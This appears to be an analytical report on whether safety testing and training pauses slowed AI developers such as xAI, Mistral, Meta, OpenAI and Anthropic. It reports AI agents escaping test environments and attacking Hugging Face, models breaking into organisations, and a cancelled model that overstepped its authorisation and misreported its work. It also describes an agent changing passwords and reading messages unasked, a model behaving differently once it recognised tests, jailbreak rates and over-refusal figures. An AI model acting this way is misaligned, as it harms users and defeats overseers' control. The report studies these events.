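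SpaceX listed its shares in June at $135 each, in a record-setting offering. By 20 October the price had reached $147.79 and the company was worth about $2 trillion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. That valuation also covers rockets and the satellite internet service Starlink, so it can't show what investors think of Grok.

The accounts of SpaceX's AI unit look impressive at first sight.

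| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $0.81 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $1.7 billion | profit of $0.43 billion |

Most of the SpaceX AI unit's revenue came from renting out computing capacity, and the unit also includes the social network X, so its revenue is not directly comparable to the $10 billion OpenAI had in the same quarter of 2026. The customers renting this capacity include Google, the start-up Reflection AI and Anthropic. Anthropic, which has the highest safety grade of any developer, is therefore paying the owner of xAI, which has an F, to use its chips. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that SpaceX's filing does not identify its customers' industries, and the company's reported totals don't show how much Grok earned.

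The AI unit's reported operating profit does not yet include most of the $16.4 billion it spent on equipment and buildings in the quarter, because companies spread such costs over several years. That spending was more than twice the unit's revenue. SpaceX has warned that the unit will need sustained investment before it can make profits consistently.

The Grok app's average number of daily users fell by 28 percent between April and early July 2026, according to data from the research company Apptopia in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. Grok's market share fell from 10.6 percent in May to 8.7 percent in June.

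Grok Bot, a newer product, launched around August and grew quickly. It carries out tasks on its own cloud computer, even when the user is away. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports about 800,000 paid weekly users in October. If all of them had paid the top price of $200 a month, revenue from Grok Bot would have been $480 million a quarter, or about 6 percent of the AI unit's revenue. SpaceX then cut how much customers could use it. Musk explained on 1 November that the cost of running it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

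xAI also tries to attract customers by refusing less. It stated in the Grok 4.5 card that it does not restrict any legitimate use, and SpaceXAI has argued that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping someone misuse biology. The market version of the claim predicts that such a policy wins customers. It may have won some, but it did not stop the Grok app from losing users in the spring of 2026.

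### The image scandal of January 2026

Around the New Year, people on X used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested Grok's website, its account on X and its mobile app, which Apple's store rated as suitable from the age of 13. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, rated Grok's risk as "Unacceptable" because of its safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation.

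The bans show that weak safeguards can shut a developer out of a market. Unlike the restrictions on DeepSeek's app, they followed directly from what xAI's chatbot produced. But they were brief and covered countries where xAI probably earned little of its income.

There is less evidence that the scandal drove customers away. The 28 percent fall in daily users is measured from April, three months after the scandal, and Grok's ageing models explain it at least as well. xAI still completed its January funding round and the merger with SpaceX. Investors had probably agreed to much of the funding before the scandal broke, so the round is weak evidence of how they reacted. The scandal could still cost xAI more in fines or lost business contracts.

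### Causes of the rise and fall

Money and computing power explain most of xAI's rise. The company went from its first model to within a point of the record in 20 months. It could not have done this without a great many chips, however little it spent on safety. Releasing Grok 4 before its safety documents were ready gained xAI only weeks. Axios notes that X also gave Grok large amounts of human writing, live information and a ready supply of users and testers. These advantages explain Grok's audience better than its scores in mathematics or abstract puzzles, which depend little on social media posts.

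The recovery in 2026 also had causes other than reduced caution. Grok 4.5 used a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then answering users on X, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). It was also trained on the coding company Cursor's records of how programmers work, and Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* credits Cursor with part of the improvement. By then, xAI was publishing more about safety than it had when Grok 4 came out.

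A shortage of chips probably didn't cause the fall, since SpaceX had enough computing power to rent some to competitors. Staff departures may have contributed. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026, but some of them left after Grok was already about seven months behind, so those later departures can't have caused that gap.

An explanation based on xAI's strategy fits the timing better. In the year after Grok 4, xAI released a cheaper model, a more conversational model and a model that could work as several agents at once, while its rivals released models that were more capable overall. Musk announced the larger base model only in late May 2026, and xAI repeatedly postponed Grok 5. No public evidence suggests that safety testing caused those delays. After Grok 4.5 entered private testing in June, Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest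 of the year.

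## Open-weight developers that fell behind: Mistral and Meta

xAI ran Grok 4 on its own servers. Mistral and, until 2026, Meta let anyone download most of their best models, which weakens some safeguards however careful the developer is. Both companies were near the front in 2024 and well behind by the end of 2025. Meta has since recovered much of the lost ground, and Mistral has not.

### Why open weights limit safeguards

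Many safeguards work only while a model runs on the developer's servers, as Muse Spark did when Meta released it in April 2026. Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that without safeguards the model would probably pose a "high risk" of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It made the model refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored possible attackers over long periods. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer, Meta cannot monitor that use or stop it by closing an account.

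The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the released weights retain that training. But a user can train the model further on examples that answer such requests, until it also answers ones that were not in the examples. This takes far less computing power than the original training.

A developer also can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks in Muse Spark, and Meta blocked most of them in its service before launch. Meta could block jailbreaks found later in the same way, but anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can ignore a fix.

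The protection lost when a model runs without its developer's added safeguards varies a lot. In one of Meta's tests, attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0 percent of the time against the model alone and 8.2 percent of the time against the full service, so the safeguards added little. But DeepSeek's filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks.

A developer can release a model's weights and still take care over safety. It can compensate before release for the safeguards an open model lacks, as Moonshot did when it removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Meta gave Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from October 2026, extra safety training because others could modify it and run it independently, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). A closed model can also come with little evidence of care,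 as Grok 4 did.

Defenders of open weights also claim safety benefits. Mistral argued in 2023 that open models let public institutions and companies audit AI systems for flaws and detect misuse, and that they help fight censorship and bias. Outsiders did soon find flaws in Mistral's first model, but Mistral could no longer remove them from the copies in circulation. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* lists lower costs and more control over a company's own data as other benefits, though running a large model takes computing power and expertise. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a few companies should not control advanced AI.

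### Mistral's first models

Former Meta and Google researchers founded Mistral in May 2023. One of them, Guillaume Lample, had led development of Meta's Llama, and chief executive Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023). The company released its first model four months later.

Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes a 7.3-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in Mistral's own tests. Mistral called it the most powerful model for its size, but it was far behind the frontier model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

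Mistral distributed the model as a torrent, a file that downloaders pass on to each other, so no one can delete it centrally. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions and answers from the model. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reports that the model explained how to kill one's wife and described the benefits of ethnic cleansing. The model refused some other requests, such as how to beat one's wife, so it had some restraints, but they were unreliable.

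Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety testing. He said the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, while presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety was "a key design principle". After he posted the answers, Mistral added a statement that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invited others to help add one.

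In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B. VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* compares it with the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, which was then a year old. The business school professor Ethan Mollick noted that Mixtral seemed to have "no safety guardrails". Mistral had come within about a year of OpenAI seven months after its founding. Skipping safety work may have saved it some weeks, but its founders' experience probably saved it more time.

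Mistral claimed its highest position in early 2024, with a closed model. According to *Mistral Large*, a summary from the training site DAIR.AI Academy, the company billed the model as second only to GPT-4 among models available to developers through an online service. In December 2025 Mistral compared itself with a smaller group, announcing that Mistral Large 3 had entered LMArena's ranking in sixth place among open models. In July 2026 Mistral's best model scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

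That same month, Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) safety index, in the first edition to include the company. The reviewers listed no progress by Mistral, criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and wrote that its leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI. Mistral has done some safety work since. In August, it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that detects unsafe content and that customers can run alongside other models.

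### Mistral Large 4 against the leaders of October 2026

In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (September 2023), Mistral AI predicted that open models would "quickly outperform" proprietary ones for most uses. Three years later, it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by the end of October.

The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese open-weight models ahead of it. The best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size as Mistral Large 4. It scored 46 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $1.13 for Mistral Large 4 at its normal price. Mistral was still training Large 4, so its score could rise.

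Mistral Large 4 did much better in cybersecurity, partly because it refuses less. Artificial Analysis averages three tests into its Cyber Index.

| | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

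OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing on CyberGym-E2E because, according to Mistral, they refused to do the task. Artificial Analysis also marks both as having declined some tasks. On the other two tests, Astra averages 50 percent, Opus 5.5 averages 42.5 percent and Mistral Large 4 averages 33.5 percent.

A security team that needs this work done would have good reason to buy the Mistral model, as the market version of the claim predicts. But the table is poor evidence that Mistral is better at hacking. Refusing less also doesn't distinguish Mistral from its cheaper rivals, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro attempts the tasks too and has a higher total.

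Mistral's valuation rose from $260 million in September 2023 to about $24 billion three years later, when it raised $3.4 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026). The later valuation is 1.6 percent of Anthropic's at its IPO. Part of Mistral's appeal is that it offers European customers computing infrastructure in Europe, which has little to do with safety or benchmark scores. It has also started selling access to other developers' models.

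### From Llama to Muse Spark

Of the two main Western open-weight developers, Meta published far more about safety than Mistral and also came closer to the frontier. Its papers on Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024 described how Meta trained the models to refuse harmful requests and asked testers to provoke bad answers. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored within a point of the record on Epoch AI's measure.

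Llama 4 ended that run in April 2025. Meta had advertised it with the ranking of a version it never released, and the public version disappointed users. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics also alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into the training data. At the end of 2025, Meta's best model was 22 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index.

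Meta responded in June 2025 by paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. It also began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Wang's division released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The model was available mainly in Meta's own products and, unlike Llama, could not be downloaded (Fortune, 2026). Meta's safety report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the release, though the company says it did the testing before launch. The results were mixed.

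| | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98% | 75% | 95% | 59% |
| Successful attacks seeking cyber misuse | 9% | 59% | 32% | 33% |
| Successful jailbreaks over several turns (StrongREJECT) | 45% | 38% | 32% | 82% |
| Harmful agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 26% | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Successful hijacking attempts (AgentDojo) | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 3% |
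| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

Muse Spark did best in the areas where Meta had found the greatest danger, and worse as an agent. Meta said that the agent tests mostly assumed connections to outside tools that the product did not yet offer. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

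Meta seems to have kept its weights private mostly for commercial reasons, though doing so also let it monitor users. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes the closed models as an attempt to chase Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributes Meta's return to open weights in August to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that want control of their models. Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, came out in October. Meta claims that the model has reached the frontier and has the company's strongest safeguards yet, according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026).

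### The delayed Muse agent

In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". Muse is an app, an agent that runs errands and operates other software for its users. Some reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), wrongly presented this as the delay of an AI model.

By the time Muse Spark came out in April, Meta had a version of its AI agent that it could have released, according to a Meta vice president cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*. In employee tests, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta spent the following months working on the agent's safety features and launched it on 8 September.

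Three people with knowledge of an August meeting said that Zuckerberg ended the delay by declaring Muse ready despite the risks, as a rival agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was becoming popular. Two of the three said that his deputies knew of recent problems, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson disputed that Instinct had prompted the release.

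If the sources are right, Meta was careful until it faced a serious competitor, then cut its caution short, as the race model predicts. The wait did give Instinct an opening, and in September the start-up raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation.

Despite the delay, Meta kept its early lead in personal agents. By October, Muse had more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users. OpenAI launched its own agent three weeks after Meta. Muse has since given a user's address to a stranger and read private messages without permission, so an April release might have gone worse. Meta also promoted the app heavily and owns services with 3.5 billion users, advantages that few developers could count on to make up for a late start.

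Contrary to the claim, Zuckerberg argues that a lab that neglects alignment (making AI systems act as their users and developers intend) will fall behind, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He made this argument while opposing calls for an industry-wide slowdown, which would be less necessary if he were right. The argument also applies better to an agent that changes passwords than to biological weapons, where the people at risk are not the customers.

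### Whether capability or caution came first

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in FLI's safety ranking while its models were recovering.

| | Capability | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 point behind the record | Safety work published with Llama 3 |
| February 2025 | | Safety framework |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 disappoints | |
| December 2025 | 22 points behind | D, sixth place |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark released | 158-page safety report |
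| July 2026 | 8 points behind | D+, fourth place |

Meta's safety improved less than its change in rank suggests. Its grade rose by only one step, and xAI, which had been fourth, fell below it. FLI credits Meta with describing risks in more detail in its framework and with paying people who report catastrophic flaws. It also faults the company for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

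Meta adopted its safety framework before Llama 4 failed, so its caution predates its recovery. But a developer whose models are too weak to be dangerous has to do little under such a framework. Greater capability led to more caution in this respect when Meta developed Muse Spark. The model was strong enough that Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk, so Meta had to add safeguards before release under its own rules.

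Meta's hiring and spending in 2025 gave it a stronger model and the staff to test it, including a team that published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) for the next version in June. New laws may also have contributed to this safety work, since FLI notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta regained more than half of the ground it had lost while doing more visible safety work, but none of this suggests that caution made its models better.

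### Shortages of money, chips and staff

Mistral may have fallen behind simply because it lacked money. It trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips for roughly two months, or about 5.5 million chip hours if all of them ran throughout. That is less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, though Meta's chips were slower. Mistral calls its $3.4 billion funding round the largest equity round raised by a European technology company, but it is about a twentieth of the $65 billion that, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, Meta planned to spend in 2025.

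At Mistral's scale, thin safeguards could have made little difference to a 20-point gap. Matching Anthropic's 6 percent share for safety would have taken about 230 of Mistral's 3,800 chips, which would not have closed the gap whether or not they went to safety.

A lack of resources helps explain why Mistral trails the American leaders, but it is a weaker explanation for why Mistral trails Chinese developers, who have had trouble buying advanced chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash is less than a third of the size of Mistral Large 4 and scored four points higher. Mistral must therefore also be behind in training methods, data or something else money alone doesn't supply. Safety doesn't explain the gap, because Z.ai has the better safety grade.

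Meta had plenty of money and chips, so Llama 4 failed for a different reason. Losing Lample and other researchers to Mistral can't explain much of the failure either, because Llama 3.1 nearly reached the record a year after they left. Meta's remedy suggests that it blamed its staff and organisation. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, attributes the new models to the recruits and to hundreds of billions of dollars committed to infrastructure.

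## How much time safety testing takes

Meta kept its early lead in personal agents despite a delay of several months. How much safety work harms other developers competitively depends on how long it delays them and how far behind their rivals are.

A developer can lose time to safety by testing a finished model before release, withholding or restricting it, or pausing the training of new models. Only a training pause directly slows capability progress inside the company. While a finished model awaits release, the developer can train its successor, and its staff can usually use the finished model in their research.

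Delays before release also don't add up the way training pauses do. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and tests each one for six weeks. Customers get the tenth model six weeks after the developer finishes it, just as they did the first. If the developer stops all training for two weeks, every later model arrives two weeks later, and a second pause adds to that delay.

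A developer that holds back a finished model still loses sales and can't learn from how the public uses it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argues that there is a limit to what the company can learn in a lab, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

The table lists the main cases, apart from Meta's agent and the chatbots that Google and Anthropic withheld in 2022.

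| Case | Delay | Length | Cause | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Testing before release | Over six months | Safety work, mixed with other training | Developer |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testing before release | About a week | Shortened to meet a launch date | Developer |
| o3, 2025 | Testing before release | Days for some testers | Shortened because of competition, according to insiders | Developer |
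| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted release | About two months | The model's hacking ability | Developer |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended release | Probably three weeks at most | Ban on giving Mythos to foreigners | US government |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Postponed release | Over by August | Government request | Developer, at the government's request |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Training pause | Two weeks, but up to 39 days for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face, and a new model's hacking ability | Developer, after an incident |
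| Anthropic's training environments, August 2026 | Training pause | Several weeks | Security problems | Developer, after incidents |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Training pause | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Developer, after an incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled release | Two and a half to seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | The model exceeded its instructions | Developer |

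### GPT-4's six months

GPT-4 has the longest testing period on the list. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI says it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer and more aligned.

Not all of that time was a safety delay, because OpenAI also had to turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. It did this mainly by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. A forum discussion, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, raises the possibility that this work took most of the time and that the safety tests ran alongside it. One participant guesses that such training always takes about 20 percent of development time, but says this is speculation. The system card doesn't show how the time was divided, because OpenAI describes testing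 and improving the model as one continuous process.

The public also got a version of GPT-4 before its release in March. Microsoft confirmed that day that its Bing chatbot, which had insulted users in February, ran on an early version of the model. By February, OpenAI had been working on GPT-4's safety for at least five months, though Microsoft had made its own changes.

OpenAI kept its lead despite the wait. GPT-4 held the record on Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days after its release, so no rival was close enough to take advantage of the delay.

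### The shorter tests of GPT-4o and o3

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Releasing GPT-4o quickly gained OpenAI no extra time in the lead on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook GPT-4o on 20 June 2024, a little over five weeks after GPT-4o came out. With six more weeks of testing, GPT-4o would have come out too late to hold the record, but OpenAI would have led on the same days because the previous record holder was its own GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI may have gained users by releasing GPT-4o sooner, which the index doesn't measure.

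Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to a summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and other groups only days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

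The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had days to test o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, compared with six months for GPT-4. It adds that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Only Google was ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's index at the time.

GPT-4's six months included ordinary training, so the comparison exaggerates how far testing time fell. A better comparison is METR's testing of o1 and o3 for OpenAI. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR had "relatively little time" with o3, less than with o1, and said that longer tests usually give more complete results.

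Moving quickly helped OpenAI with o3. The model took the record from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each extra week of testing would have kept Google in the lead for another week. But no other developer beat o3's score until November, so OpenAI would still have led after six more weeks of testing, though for less time.

### Testing in parallel with other work

OpenAI's system card for o1 says the company gave outside experts snapshots of the o1 models from early August to mid-September 2024, while it was still training them and adding safeguards. It released the first models on 12 September. By then the experts had been testing for more than a month, but this overlapped with development, so skipping the tests wouldn't have let OpenAI release the finished models much sooner.

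Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 40 and needs until day 50 to prepare the launch. If it starts six weeks of tests on day 10, they end on day 52 and delay the launch by two days. If it waits until the model is finished, the same tests end on day 82 and delay the launch by 32 days.

The drawback of starting early is that testers examine a version the public never gets. Later training can weaken a safeguard or add a dangerous skill, so a careful developer has to repeat at least some tests on the final model.

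Parallel testing saves much less time when testers find a serious fault. If they find one on day 50, and the developer needs two weeks to retrain the model and one week to check it, the launch moves to day 71. Long testing that turns up no serious faults can therefore delay a launch less than short testing that turns up one, if the developer acts on it.

### Restricted and cancelled releases in 2026

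Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and most customers waited about two months for a model of this kind, until the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 is the public counterpart of the next Mythos model.

By November, the public no longer had to wait for Anthropic's best model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the public version, Fable, and the restricted version, Mythos, on the same day. Organisations that want to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. Anthropic still loses some sales by restricting Mythos.

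Outside testing did not noticeably slow these releases either. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the new model before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, so the evaluators had to fit their testing within those ten weeks.

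Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, the same month as the US government's ban on giving Mythos to foreigners. That ban ended on 30 June, and if the suspension ended then too, Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks at most. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but by August other companies were comparing it with rival models.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September because the model did not meet the company's own safety standards, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

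GPT-6.2 came out between 17 and 47 days after the planned release of GPT-6.1, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1, the repair delayed the release by that long. But if OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 in November, it lost several weeks of sales from an intermediate model, and GPT-6.2 was delayed little or not at all.

### Training pauses in August and September 2026

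In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. The company had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

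The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. It covered only the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided for each project whether work could safely resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new, more secure systems, so some capability research waited longer.

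OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while smaller runs continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the incident delayed the run by at most 39 days.

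*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring for dangerous behaviour adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

Monitoring could cause a longer delay than the pause. Computing power for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so it takes about 41 days to grow by 20 percent. If all of OpenAI's computing power went to monitored work, the 20 percent overhead would set the company back by about six weeks. If a quarter of it did, the overhead would be 5 percent and the setback about 11 days. The setback would happen only once, because the company's computing power would then grow as fast as before.

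OpenAI had separately paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. Such a pause can slow research even if training continues, because researchers lose a useful tool.

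*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A developer can keep training in other environments during such a pause, so it may delay progress less than a shorter halt to all training.

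OpenAI's September pause was wider than its August one. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying both resumed on 1 October.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes. It resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier that year, in a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those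 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A longer pause might have allowed time for such checks.

### The delays in index points

The frontier on Epoch AI's index rises by about 15 points a year. If a developer would otherwise improve at that pace, and all its progress stops for two weeks, it loses

15 × 14 / 365 = 0.58 points.

The same calculation gives the cost of the other delays.

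| Delay | Days | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 | 0.6 |
| Both pauses | 25 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's largest training run | up to 39 | up to 1.6 |
| From GPT-6.1's planned release to GPT-6.2 | 17 to 47 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| A delay as long as GPT-4's, at today's pace | 182 | 7.5 |

The figures for the training pauses are probably too high, because other work continued. If half of OpenAI's usual progress came from work that the August pause did not affect, the loss was 0.3 points. But a developer that is improving faster loses more progress during a pause. A developer improving at 29 points a year, the rate METR reported for Anthropic's recent models, would lose 1.1 points in a complete two-week halt.

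Whether a loss of this size matters depends on who is behind. The next table uses scores from 17 July 2026, just before OpenAI's pauses, and converts each gap in scores into days, assuming progress of 15 points a year.

| Rival | Safety grade | Behind Anthropic | Behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | 0.8 points, 19 days | |
| Moonshot AI | Not graded | 5.2 points, 127 days | 4.4 points, 107 days |
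| Google DeepMind | C | 7.9 points, 192 days | 7.1 points, 173 days |
| Meta | D+ | 8.2 points, 200 days | 7.4 points, 180 days |
| xAI | F | 8.6 points, 209 days | 7.8 points, 190 days |

Anthropic and OpenAI were so close that a three-week delay could have changed their order. The gap had been about as small when Anthropic took the record in June. ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro at the time. But OpenAI's two pauses together lasted only about a seventh as long as the time gap between it and Google DeepMind, the nearest graded company with a lower safety score.

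DeepSeek was still about 170 days behind the record after its recovery in August, so neither a two-week nor a six-week pause would have let it catch up.

Short delays still matter to the leading companies, because leads after GPT-4's have lasted a median of only about seven weeks. A developer's lead starts when it releases a record-setting model and ends when a rival releases a better one. If the developer delays its release by three weeks and the rival doesn't, a seven-week lead shrinks to four. A seven-week delay eliminates the lead, even if the developer's research hasn't slowed.

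A six-month delay like GPT-4's would now leave OpenAI's public models 7.5 points less capable than they could have been, which is more than OpenAI's July lead over Google DeepMind. In 2022, OpenAI could wait that long without losing its lead because its rivals were much further behind.

### Whether a delay cost anyone the lead

OpenAI still took the record after its August pause. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored the model at 167, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5 in the summer. OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before the pause, so any lost progress would have affected later models.

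OpenAI lost first place that autumn. In early September it was tied with Anthropic at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic moved ahead on 22 September with Claude Opus 5.5, but OpenAI's second pause had begun only two days earlier, so that pause can't have been the cause. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

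OpenAI did not regain the lead when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Ten days later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was still first with 65 points. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The price difference could matter to customers, because Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Fable's cost at $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models compared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also stresses efficiency, including the new models' lower token use on demanding tasks.

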